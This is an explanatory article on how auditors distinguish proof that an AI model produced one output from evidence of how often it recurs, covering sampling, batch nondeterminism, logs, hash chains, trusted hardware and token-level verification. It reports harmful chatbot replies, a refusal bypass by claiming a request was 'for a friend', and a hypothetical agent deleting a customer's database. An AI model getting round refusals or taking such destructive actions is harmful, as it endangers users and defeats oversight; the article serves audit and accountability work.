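# Attestation and reproduction: two standards of evidence for AI audits and incident reviews

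## What is the difference between "it did" and "it would do it again"?

People may claim that an AI model gave a certain answer on a certain day, or that it gives such answers often or rarely, or would give this one again. Attestation supports the first kind of claim with evidence that a particular model, in a particular configuration, produced a particular output on one occasion. Reproduction, which means running the model again under stated conditions to see whether and how often the behaviour recurs, supports the second. Auditors, incident investigators, regulators and courts meet both kinds of claim, and good evidence for one can be nearly useless for the other.

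Suppose a user publishes a transcript of a conversation in which a chatbot told them to double their dose of a heart medicine. The company behind the chatbot asks it the same question 20 times, gets 20 sensible answers and announces that it cannot reproduce the problem. Both may be telling the truth, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

The user's report and the company's 20 clean attempts can both be accurate. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer once in every 100 attempts on average, there is about an 82% chance that 20 attempts will all come out clean (0.99^20). That rate is still a concern, because if 100,000 people asked the question, about 1,000 would get a dangerous answer.

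Both sides could also be right if the company did not really run the same thing.

### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training has fixed. The user's question is the prompt. The model usually also receives the company's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps notes from past chats or documents from a search. Together, these make up the context. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

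Picking a token this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If the odds between two tokens are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they become 81 to 1 at 0.5 and 3 to 1 at 2. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

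Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, cite a 2025 test by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 temperature-zero answers to one prompt included 80 different texts, mostly because of how servers group requests.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits. A consumer app and the programming interface (API) that developers use may run the same weights in different harnesses. An evaluation is a planned test in which someone runs a model in a harness on chosen tasks and scores the results. An audit is an examination of a company's claims by someone independent of the people who made them.

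The company may have run its 20 clean runs honestly and still have tested something different from what the user encountered. The user's conversation might have gone on for 40 turns before the bad advice, while the company typed only the last question into an empty window. Or the company might have changed the model in the meantime and kept its name, a problem known as drift.

### The two claims written out

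An occurrence claim, a claim that something happened at least once, concerns a single tuple:

(W, C, x, r, y, t)

To say "it did" is to claim that, at time t, a model with weights W, running in configuration C (the harness and its settings), received the full input x and, with random draws r, returned the output y. Each item is specific to that one run, and no later run can change whether the claim is true.

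A rate claim concerns a probability:

p = Pr(output falls in B | W, C, x)

Here B is a class of outputs, such as all replies that recommend an unsafe dose. The random draws r don't appear because p averages over them. The time t doesn't appear either, which is valid only while W and C stay the same. People often use "rate" more broadly, for example to mean how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice to the public. That rate is an average of p over many different inputs, and it means little unless the person quoting it describes those inputs.

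The move from a single output y to a class B matters because a long reply is unlikely to recur word for word. If a reply has 200 tokens and each had a 90% chance of being picked, the chance of that exact reply is 0.9 to the power 200, or about seven in ten billion. The model is very unlikely to produce it again, even if it recommends an unsafe dose in half of its answers. So anyone who tries to reproduce a behaviour first has to decide which outputs would count as the same behaviour, and two honest parties can decide differently.

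A single authentic transcript refutes the claim that the model never behaves this way under those conditions. Sampling can only pick tokens whose probability is above zero, so the probability of the recorded reply, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, is also above zero. The probability of the behavior, p, is at least as large as that product. But the transcript is little help in estimating p, since it could come from a model that gives dangerous advice one time in three or one time in ten million. A publicized transcript is even weaker evidence that the behavior is common, because people share the conversations that alarm them, and across a billion conversations an answer with a one-in-ten-million chance will turn up about 100 times.

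Clean re-runs are equally limited. They put an upper bound on p, which falls as the number of runs grows, but they are only indirect evidence about the user's transcript. Twenty are far too few to suggest that the transcript was forged or edited. That would start to look like the better explanation if many thousands of runs under matching conditions never produced anything like the disputed answer.

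### Four combinations

A behaviour may or may not have left a record, and it may or may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it. Most of these four combinations occur in real cases.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, collected both a record and repeat runs for *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). Researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds and held conversations of up to two hours on each, including 20 prompts per account about self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse. They then sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The conversations are evidence that ChatGPT gave harmful advice to accounts registered to children. The 1,200 responses are evidence of a high rate of harmful responses, but only for the API, the prompts CCDH wrote and CCDH's notion of harm. They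 don't measure the share of teenagers' chats that go wrong. The researchers also found that they could get round a refusal by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation, so a small change in x can change p a lot.

A record may also exist without a reproduction. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student "Please die. Please." after a series of innocuous questions. The student's sister posted screenshots and a legitimate link to the conversation, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Google acknowledged that the reply violated its policy guidelines and said it appeared to be "an isolated incident". The link and Google's acknowledgement are evidence that the reply occurred, but "isolated" is a claim about how often such replies occur, and one conversation cannot show whether it is true.

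Several transcripts are not necessarily better than one at showing how often a system will repeat a behavior. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (October 2026) reports that the technology news site received dozens of messages over several months that seemed to be AI-written. Staff began asking the senders how they had found the site, and looked at a small set of ChatGPT conversations in which, according to the senders, the chatbot had suggested contacting 404 Media and in some instances drafted the message. EconoTimes notes that these cases do not show how often ChatGPT steers people to journalists. The newsroom hears only from people who wrote to it, so it doesn't know how many similar conversations never led to an email, and another hundred such emails wouldn't change that.

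In the reverse case, someone can repeat a behaviour but has no record of the original. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. His blood bromide was 1,700 mg/L, against a normal upper limit of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors did not have his conversation log, and wrote that they "will never be able to know with certainty" what he had read. They could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

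The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. This makes the patient's story much more believable, and it establishes that p was above zero for that version and that question. But the doctors did not know his wording, what he had typed earlier, or which version had answered. The patient recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, and the case report adds that this was likely for other purposes, such as cleaning. No number of new queries can show whether the answer he saw made that purpose plain or offered bromide as a seasoning.

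The remaining case has neither attestation nor reproduction. For example, a user remembers getting alarming advice a year ago from a model that the company has since withdrawn, and has deleted the chat. A few attempts to get the same advice from the model's successor fail. The user may be right, but their memory is the only evidence, and the failed attempts on a different model hardly count against it.

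### Replaying a run and sampling afresh

"Running it again" can mean two different procedures. In exact replay, the investigator uses the same weights, input, settings and random seed (the starting number from which software generates its random draws) and tries to reproduce the same output token by token. In resampling, the investigator lets the randomness vary and counts how often the behaviour appears.

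Exact replay tests a record. If a log gives W, C, x and r, and the replay matches the logged text through hundreds of tokens, it is very unlikely that somebody made up the text by hand. The match confirms that W, C, x and r together yield y, but it doesn't confirm the time t. A dishonest company could run its own model with different seeds until it got a flattering answer, then log that answer with last year's date. That log would replay perfectly, so dating the event requires other evidence.

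A mismatch is harder to interpret. The log may be false, or the replay may have differed in some detail of the hardware or serving software. Such details can be controlled. In the test that Ozturk and Aydiner cite, replacing some of the low-level routines that do the model's arithmetic made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model somewhat.

Exact replay can't be used to estimate a rate p strictly between 0 and 1, because that requires fresh randomness in each run. A thousand replays at temperature 1 with the same seed provide only one independent sample. At temperature 0 in a fully controlled setup, the output isn't random, so p is either 0 or 1 for any one input, and a single run shows which.

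Resampling can start partway through a run. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a task through many steps with tools, deletes a customer's database at step 40. An investigator restores the transcript up to step 39, lets the agent continue 100 times, and sees it delete the database 50 times. The estimated deletion rate is 50%, given everything that led up to step 39. If only one run in 200 reaches that point in the same way, about one run in 400 from the start would end in deletion by this path. Both figures are correct, but either could mislead a reader who doesn't know where the sampling began.

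### Where the words come from

Attestation has an established meaning in computer security. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, defines the roles involved. An Attester, typically a device, produces "believable information about itself", called Evidence. One part of the device measures another, such as the code it is about to start, and signs the measurement with a cryptographic key. A Verifier compares the Evidence with reference values under a stated policy. A Relying Party, such as a company network, uses the Verifier's result to decide whether to let the device in.

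This kind of attestation concerns the state of a machine, so applying the word to a particular answer from a particular model stretches its meaning. But one principle carries over well. Birkholz and colleagues write that claims are normally not self-asserted, and that each layer of the system instead measures the next one up, with an outside Endorser typically vouching for the bottom layer. A transcript that a company types up from its own logs is backed only by the company's word.

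Accountants use "attestation" more broadly. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, defines an attest engagement in *AT Section 101* as one in which an accountant reports on subject matter, or an assertion about it, for which another party is responsible. The subject matter can be a process, an organisation's behaviour over a period, or a historical event, such as the price of a basket of goods on a certain date. An attest report could therefore address either an occurrence claim or a rate claim, so "attestation" in this sense doesn't distinguish the two. "Assurance report" is a safer name for the accountant's document. Anyone measuring rates could borrow the PCAOB's rule that accountants must decline work when the criteria are too subjective for competent people to get reasonably consistent measurements. A rate of "harmful"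 answers, for example, needs a definition of harmful that competent people can apply with reasonable consistency.

The terms for re-running things are even less consistent. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that some fields call reproducibility what others call replicability, and vice versa. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. Exact replay is close to reproducibility in this sense. Resampling generates new data every time, so it is closer to replicability, or to what measurement scientists call repeatability, where the same operator repeats a measurement with the same equipment soon afterwards. "Reproduction", as a name for any re-running of a model,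 covers all of these.

The National Academies also take into account the uncertainty inherent in the system under study when judging whether studies are consistent. By that standard, two teams have not contradicted each other if one sees a behaviour once in 20 runs and the other sees it in none of 20.

AI auditing does not yet have a named standard that separates attestation from reproduction, although some writers have come close to the distinction. Ozturk and Aydiner separate record determinism, where anyone who repeats the checks on a stored record gets the same verdict, from generation determinism, where the model gives the same answer again. Because generation determinism is so hard to achieve, they argue that re-running a model is not a dependable way to find out what it did earlier: "An audit has to rest on a record made at the time." Both work for the organisation that builds the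 record-keeping system they describe, so they have an interest in this conclusion. It is right for occurrence claims but too sweeping for rate claims, because a flawless log of one conversation leaves p almost as uncertain as before. They also state that an intact record can preserve a wrong answer.

Their paper contains a good example of why a missing record matters. They compared a model of 252 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) with one of 642 million, and reported that the two matched the expected answer on 8.0% and 8.8% of the answerable questions. Later they discovered that the scoring program had been accepting spurious matches. They could have corrected the percentages by scoring the old answers again with a better program, but the original outputs were missing. New runs might well show whether the larger model is better, but not what the two published percentages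 should have been.

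## Why does the same model answer differently when it is run again?

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks tokens at random. The rest comes from how servers do arithmetic, text the user never sees, and changes to the model or to the websites and files an agent works with.

### Random draws

Suppose a model is advising a patient about a dose, and its next word could be "keep", "halve" or "double". The raw scores for these words are 3, 1 and 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software divides each by the temperature, raises e (about 2.718) to that power, and divides by the total for all three. Before the final division, the values are 20.1, 2.7 and 1 at temperature 1, and 403.4, 7.4 and 1 at temperature 0.5.

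| Next word | Raw score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 3 | 84.4% | 98.0% |
| halve | 1 | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| double | 0 | 4.2% | 0.24% |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the dangerous word about 17 times rarer. Someone who runs the prompt 20 times has a 58% chance of seeing "double" at least once at temperature 1, but about 5% at 0.5. A reviewer who tests at a lower temperature than the product uses can easily miss the problem.

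If the probabilities stay the same, fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable. OpenAI added a seed setting to its API in 2023, along with a "fingerprint" that identifies its server configuration. It promised only its best effort to make outputs repeatable, in *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has since deprecated the setting in one interface and left it out of the newer one.

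Customers have also lost control of the temperature on some leading models. Anthropic has rejected non-default temperatures on its Claude models since Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Migration guide*. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only permitted value for that model. OpenAI rejects a temperature setting on GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to many providers. Outside auditors therefore can't turn down the randomness on these models, but differences in their temperature settings can no longer cause them to get different rates.

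Temperature zero was never a complete solution anyway. Anthropic tells developers who relied on it that it "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

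A machine that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 1000 + 4 + 4 − 1000, depending on how it groups the numbers. The true total is 8. Working from left to right, the machine gets 1004 and rounds it to 1000. It loses the second 4 in the same way, and subtracting 1000 leaves 0. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again rounds to 1000, but the second gives −996, which fits in three digits, so the total is 4.

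On real hardware, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and gets 102 different totals.

A busy server changes the order of additions as follows:

1. The server groups requests from many users into a batch, because its graphics processors (GPUs) are most efficient when they handle many at once. Requests join and leave between one token and the next, so the size of the batch keeps changing.
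2. To score the candidate tokens, the GPU has to add up long rows of numbers. Each request has rows of its own.
3. With a small batch, much of the GPU would sit idle, so the software splits a row between several of its cores and then combines their subtotals. With a large batch, it gives each core whole rows. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers, which the GPU adds as (a+b)+(c+d) in a small batch and as a+b+c+d in a larger one.
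4. The four numbers in the example above would total 4 in the small batch and 0 in the larger one. If that total is the score for "keep", and "halve" scores 2, then software running at temperature zero picks "keep" when the server is quiet and "halve" when it is busy.
5. The chosen word joins the context, and from then on the model is continuing a different text.

The errors in a real model are usually much smaller, so they change the choice of token only when two candidates are almost tied. But an answer of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 chances for that to happen. Other users' requests can affect the answer only by changing the shape of the batch, so their words don't leak into the answer.

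Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model normally generates text without any step whose result depends on the order in which a GPU's cores finish. It found that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. Many engineers had blamed such steps for the varying answers, because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) still lists these steps as an additional cause, because some software libraries use them for speed. If Thinking Machines Lab is right about the usual case, a server that received identical traffic again would return identical answers, but no user can make the traffic repeat exactly.

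The lab ran the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, 1,000 times at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common full text appeared only 78 times. So even with the right model, prompt and settings, an investigator trying to reproduce one of these answers would have had at most about an 8% chance of matching it, and a failed match would not be evidence of forgery.

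He fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These "batch-invariant" kernels made the lab's answers identical. A speed test on a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement, still about 62% longer than the standard time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34%.

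Large models under heavy load can slow down much more. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut a server's text output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one user who needs determinism forces everyone in the same batch onto the slow kernels, which reduced output by 56% in its test. The paper suggests this may be why people use deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification.

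Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps most of the fast kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model writes. One step of writing for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun guarantees identical output only when the weights, settings, hardware, software and division of work between GPUs are the same, which seriously limits its use for checking an answer by recomputing it on other machines.

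vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now include a deterministic mode. *Batch Invariance* describes vLLM's mode, which is still in beta and works on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. Its developers have checked it on dozens of open-weight models. *Deterministic Inference* describes SGLang's mode, which is off by default and also covers temperatures above zero, where the same seed returns the same answer. A laboratory that evaluates an open-weight model can therefore make its runs replayable if it turns the mode on beforehand.

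### How far scores move

The same effects can change test scores as well as wording. In 2024, Atil and colleagues saw accuracy vary by up to 15% across repeated runs of five models with supposedly deterministic settings, according to Ozturk and Aydiner. A later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing only the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could significantly change a model's responses. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the chain of thought and then the answer.

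This kind of noise can be mistaken for a real effect. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to draft safety analyses of engineered systems. The researchers gave the tool different sets of written principles and counted how many of the principles appeared in its analyses. In an early exploratory run, coverage jumped to 100%. The jump did not recur when they repeated the comparison under deterministic settings, and they reported this openly.

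### Text the user never sees

Two people who type the same question on the same day may give the model quite different inputs, because the standing instructions, saved notes and search results in its context can differ. A screenshot of either conversation would not show those parts of the input.

Even a list of the documents a system retrieved may not show which text reached the model. Ozturk and Aydiner found that in 118 of 221 selected cases, their software had cut out the passage with the right answer before the text reached the model. After they repaired the software, the passage got through in all 221. A log of only the retrieved documents could have included the right source every time, and a reviewer would have blamed the model for not using it.

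Some of the hidden text is reasoning that recent Claude models produce before they answer. The API returns it in "thinking blocks", which contain no readable text unless the developer asks for a summary. The developer sends the blocks back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, blocks from these two models work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If an outside auditor replays a customer's stored conversation from an unlinked account, the API removes the blocks without returning an error. The auditor gets a normal-looking answer that doesn't draw on the earlier reasoning, and has to turn on a setting to see what the API removed.

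Anthropic also restricts edits. If someone changes an earlier message, the instructions or the tools and then sends back the thinking that followed, the API returns an error by default. The developer can choose to drop the affected thinking blocks instead. Either way, an investigator can't test the effect of one message by changing it and holding the rest of the run fixed.

The model may also change during a conversation. When Fable 5.2's safety filters decline a request, a developer can have the API retry it on Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which doesn't receive Fable's reasoning. Consecutive answers in one transcript may therefore come from different models, so a record should include both the model the developer requested and the model that produced each answer.

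### A world that has changed

An agent's input includes whatever its tools return. An agent that bought a $400 plane ticket on Monday may buy a different one on Tuesday because the fares have changed. The agent's own actions can also change what its tools return. If it deleted a database on the first run, the database will be missing on the second unless somebody first restores it from a copy.

The tools also change. Anthropic warns developers whose agents connect to outside tool servers that the list of available tools can change between requests. On every platform except Amazon's Bedrock, Fable 5.2 rejects an older tool for operating a computer. Testing how the newer model would have handled an old incident involving that tool may therefore require changing the harness, and the test would then compare harnesses as well as models.

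Investigators can partly avoid this by saving every tool result and replaying it. Replay works as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If the agent opens a web page on the re-run that it skipped the first time, the recording has nothing to return. The investigator then has to fetch the current version of the page, make up a plausible one, or stop. This problem is usually less common when resampling from a late point in the transcript than when starting over, because the agent has less of the run left in which to act differently.

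### Models that change under the same name

Drift became a public issue in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. Anyone who relied in June on a March test of "GPT-4" was using results from a different model.

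Providers design some model names to be reassigned to new versions. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, though it recommends its GPT-6 models for developers' products. A log that records only "chat-latest" can't identify the model unless it also has a reliable date. Fixed names identify a model more reliably, and Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as one. The servers can still change under a fixed name. When OpenAI introduced seeds, it said it might change the numerical configuration of its infrastructure a few times a year.

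Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a model has changed. By April 2026, users had complained for weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that nobody could trust it with complex engineering any more. Some users suspected Anthropic of scaling the model back to save money or computing power. Anthropic denied that any changes it had made were meant to redirect computing resources to other projects. Because that denial was about motive, it leaves open whether the company had changed anything that users would notice. The complaints don't settle the matter either, because people's tasks and expectations also change. Better evidence would come from running a fixed set of prompts many times before the complaints began and again afterwards.

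Outsiders can still test a model that has drifted. But once a provider withdraws a model whose weights it never published, outsiders can't run it at all, and if the provider deletes the weights, no one can.

### What a reviewer can do about each cause

Better records remove much of the uncertainty about context and tools. The most useful record is the complete text given to the model at every step, after any cutting and rearranging, along with the settings, the exact model name and every tool result. Copies of files and databases need to date from before the agent used them. An open-weight model running in a deterministic mode can be replayed exactly if the record also includes the seed, the software version, and the type and number of GPUs.

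When a model is hosted, only the provider can supply the standing instructions of its own app, say which model handled each request, disclose changes to its servers, keep old weights and run the model in a deterministic mode. If the original answer came from an ordinary server, switching to deterministic kernels afterwards makes the new runs agree with one another, but they may all differ from the original. To reproduce the original arithmetic, the investigator would need a record of how the batch changed at every token, as well as the same hardware and software.

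Nobody can recover a web page, random draw or set of model weights that was never saved. An occurrence claim that depends on one of these has to rely on whatever records already exist.

A measurement of how often a behaviour occurs should include even the noise from batching if users are exposed to it. On an ordinary server, the model in the Feynman test wrote "New York City" in 0.8% of its temperature-zero answers. A deterministic mode would give either 0% or 100%, and neither is the rate that users of the ordinary server would see.

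## How can anyone prove that a given model produced a given output?

Someone who wants to prove that a chatbot gave a certain answer can offer anything from a screenshot to a mathematical proof. These kinds of evidence differ mainly in whom the other side has to trust, which may be the user, the company that runs the model, the maker of a chip or someone with a copy of the weights. A mathematical proof removes the need to trust any of them, but the other side still has to trust the software that checks the proof.

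### Screenshots, exports and company logs

A screenshot requires trust in the person who took it. Web browsers let users edit a page's text before capturing it, so a forger needs no image-editing software and leaves no trace in the picture. Even a genuine screenshot omits the hidden context and often the earlier turns of the conversation.

Some chatbots let users download their conversations. A download usually includes the whole exchange and its dates, but the user can edit the file. A share link, like the one in the Gemini case, is better evidence because the company hosts the page and the user can't rewrite the model's replies there. The page may still leave out instructions that the user had saved in the settings.

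The company's log can include everything the user never saw, such as the full context, the exact model and the settings. But outsiders then have to trust the company, which may be the party they are accusing. The log can also mislead even when the company is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and kept the software from picking the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A log from those weeks could have listed the right model and settings beside text that the model would hardly ever have produced when running properly.

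### Signatures and hash chains

A company can sign each log entry with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone who has the private key can make it. If the company sends the user a signed copy of each answer, the user can later show what the company signed, even if the company has deleted its log.

Signatures alone don't stop a company from rewriting its own log, because it can sign the new version too. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number, which serves as the text's fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on both the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

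In a toy version that can be worked by hand, the log records only the dose, in milligrams, that a chatbot recommended. Each fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of the dose and 7 times the previous fingerprint. The chain starts from 11, so a first dose of 40 mg gives 7 × 11 + 40 = 117, and the first fingerprint is 17.

| Entry | Original dose | Original fingerprint | Dose after a later edit | Recomputed fingerprint |
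|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 17 | 40 | 17 |
| 2 | 80 | 99 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 33 |

The company gives the last fingerprint, 13, to an auditor. A month later, someone at the company changes the second dose from 80 to 40. The auditor recomputes the chain and gets 33 instead of 13, although nobody touched the third entry. Deleting the second entry would also be detectable, because the chain would then end in 39.

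With only 100 possible fingerprints, the company could easily find other doses that lead to 13. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same output.

The auditor's copy is essential because, if only the company keeps the fingerprints, it can edit an entry, recompute everything after it and present a consistent chain. Even with the auditor's copy, checking the chain cannot detect a log that was wrong from the start. If the company had originally written 40 instead of 80, it would have given the auditor 33. If it had never logged the second answer, it would have given the auditor 39. In both cases, every later check would succeed.

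*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a standard format for signed receipts. It is an individual's draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's site and has no official standing. It expires in February 2027 and, according to its notice, should be cited only as "work in progress".

The proposed receipt contains a fingerprint of the request, the name of the model, a time, and a field that records whether the system passed the request to the model or blocked it. It has no field for the model's answer, so it can't support a claim about what the model said. Chueayen describes another draft, by Tsyrulnikov, that covers the output and adds evidence from trusted hardware.

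Chueayen acknowledges the other gaps. The company that issues the receipt chooses the time written on it, and nothing in the receipt shows that the named model ran. Chaining is optional, and a company can leave a decision out of the chain. Finding the omission requires a record that the company didn't produce, such as users' own copies. Anyone who steals the signing key can backdate new receipts, and nothing in the format lets a reviewer tell them from genuine old ones.

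A public append-only log lets outsiders detect backdated entries. The company regularly publishes the log's latest fingerprint where outsiders can copy it, and any entry the fingerprint covers must have existed by the time they copied it. If the company invented a flattering answer today and dated it last year, the answer would not match any fingerprint in last year's copies. To keep conversations private, the company can publish a Merkle root, a single fingerprint computed from the fingerprints of many entries, and later show that one entry was among them without revealing the rest.

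Such a log still depends on outsiders comparing their copies, since a dishonest company could show different versions to different people. It also can't reveal whether the company left out an answer or recorded it falsely.

### Hardware that signs for what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement about what code it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one for audits in which the company won't hand over its weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. The procedure is as follows:

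1. **Loading.** The processor starts the environment from a software image that anyone can inspect. The environment creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
2. **Measurement.** The secure chip computes fingerprints of the firmware and the image, and signs them together with the new public key. The company and the auditor compare the fingerprints with those of the image they agreed on, and check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key.
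3. **Uploading.** The company encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only this environment can read them. The environment computes fingerprints of all three.
4. **Testing.** The environment runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test code and the model from interfering with the rest of the system, and outputs one overall result.
5. **Signed statement.** The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions.
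6. **Public registry.** The environment publishes the statement in a public log.

A user can then send prompts to the model in another such environment, which first checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log. With each reply, the user gets a signed statement linking the model, prompt, reply and audit result. This statement is an attestation of a single output, and the user could later show it to a regulator.

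The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues quantized the model, storing each weight in four bits instead of 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the enclave version got 51.4% of the questions right and the GPU version got 58.9%. On a test of toxic replies, the rate was 2.4% for the enclave version and 2.6% for the GPU version.

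The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Much of the difference came from using CPUs instead of GPUs, since the same cores without the enclave already cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

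The lower MMLU score points to a problem with the design. A company can audit a quantized copy, deploy the full model, and rely on a signed statement that the copy came from that model. That statement can be true even if the two models behave differently. Context-length settings also differed in the prototype, so quantization may not explain the whole gap in scores. But measuring the full model's error rate still requires testing the full model.

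The signed statement also doesn't show that the software it identifies is free of bugs, and everyone has to trust the hardware vendor. Schnabl and colleagues mention several published attacks on this kind of hardware, including one from 2025 that uses memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protection NVIDIA declares for its H100 GPU does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

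That exclusion matters in an audit because the company being audited may own the building and the machines. If it extracted a chip's signing key, it could sign statements about tests that never took place. Statements from hardware held by a third party would therefore be stronger evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the procedure on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which statement to believe, although a break in any one system could then leak the model or the questions. The approach also needs chips that support it. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that protocols built on confidential-computing GPUs don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

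### Running the model again to check the past

Rerunning a model can provide evidence that it produced a transcript if the verifier has the weights, the input and the random seed. The verifier checks whether the model would have chosen the transcript's tokens with the same random draws. Exact replay often fails on ordinary servers because of rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called Token-DiFR, which checks each token given the transcript's preceding text.

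Most serving software chooses a token by adding a random number to each candidate's raw score and picking the candidate with the highest total. With random numbers from the right distribution, this is equivalent to drawing from the model's probabilities. In the earlier dosing example, the scores for "keep", "halve" and "double" were 3, 1 and 0. If the seed gives the random numbers −0.5, 2.1 and 0.3, the totals at temperature 1 are 2.5, 3.1 and 0.3, so the server picks "halve".

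The verifier uses the same seed and gets nearly the same totals. If the transcript contains "halve", the gap between the expected token's total and the recorded token's total is 0. The gap is 0.6 if it contains "keep" and 2.8 if it contains "double". Rounding can reverse a near tie but can't plausibly explain a gap of 2.8. Token-DiFR caps extreme gaps, averages the results over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is larger than hardware differences alone would produce.

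Checking an output is often three to five times faster than generating it, because the verifier can process the whole transcript in one pass. The provider has no extra work if it already uses a known sampling method and seed.

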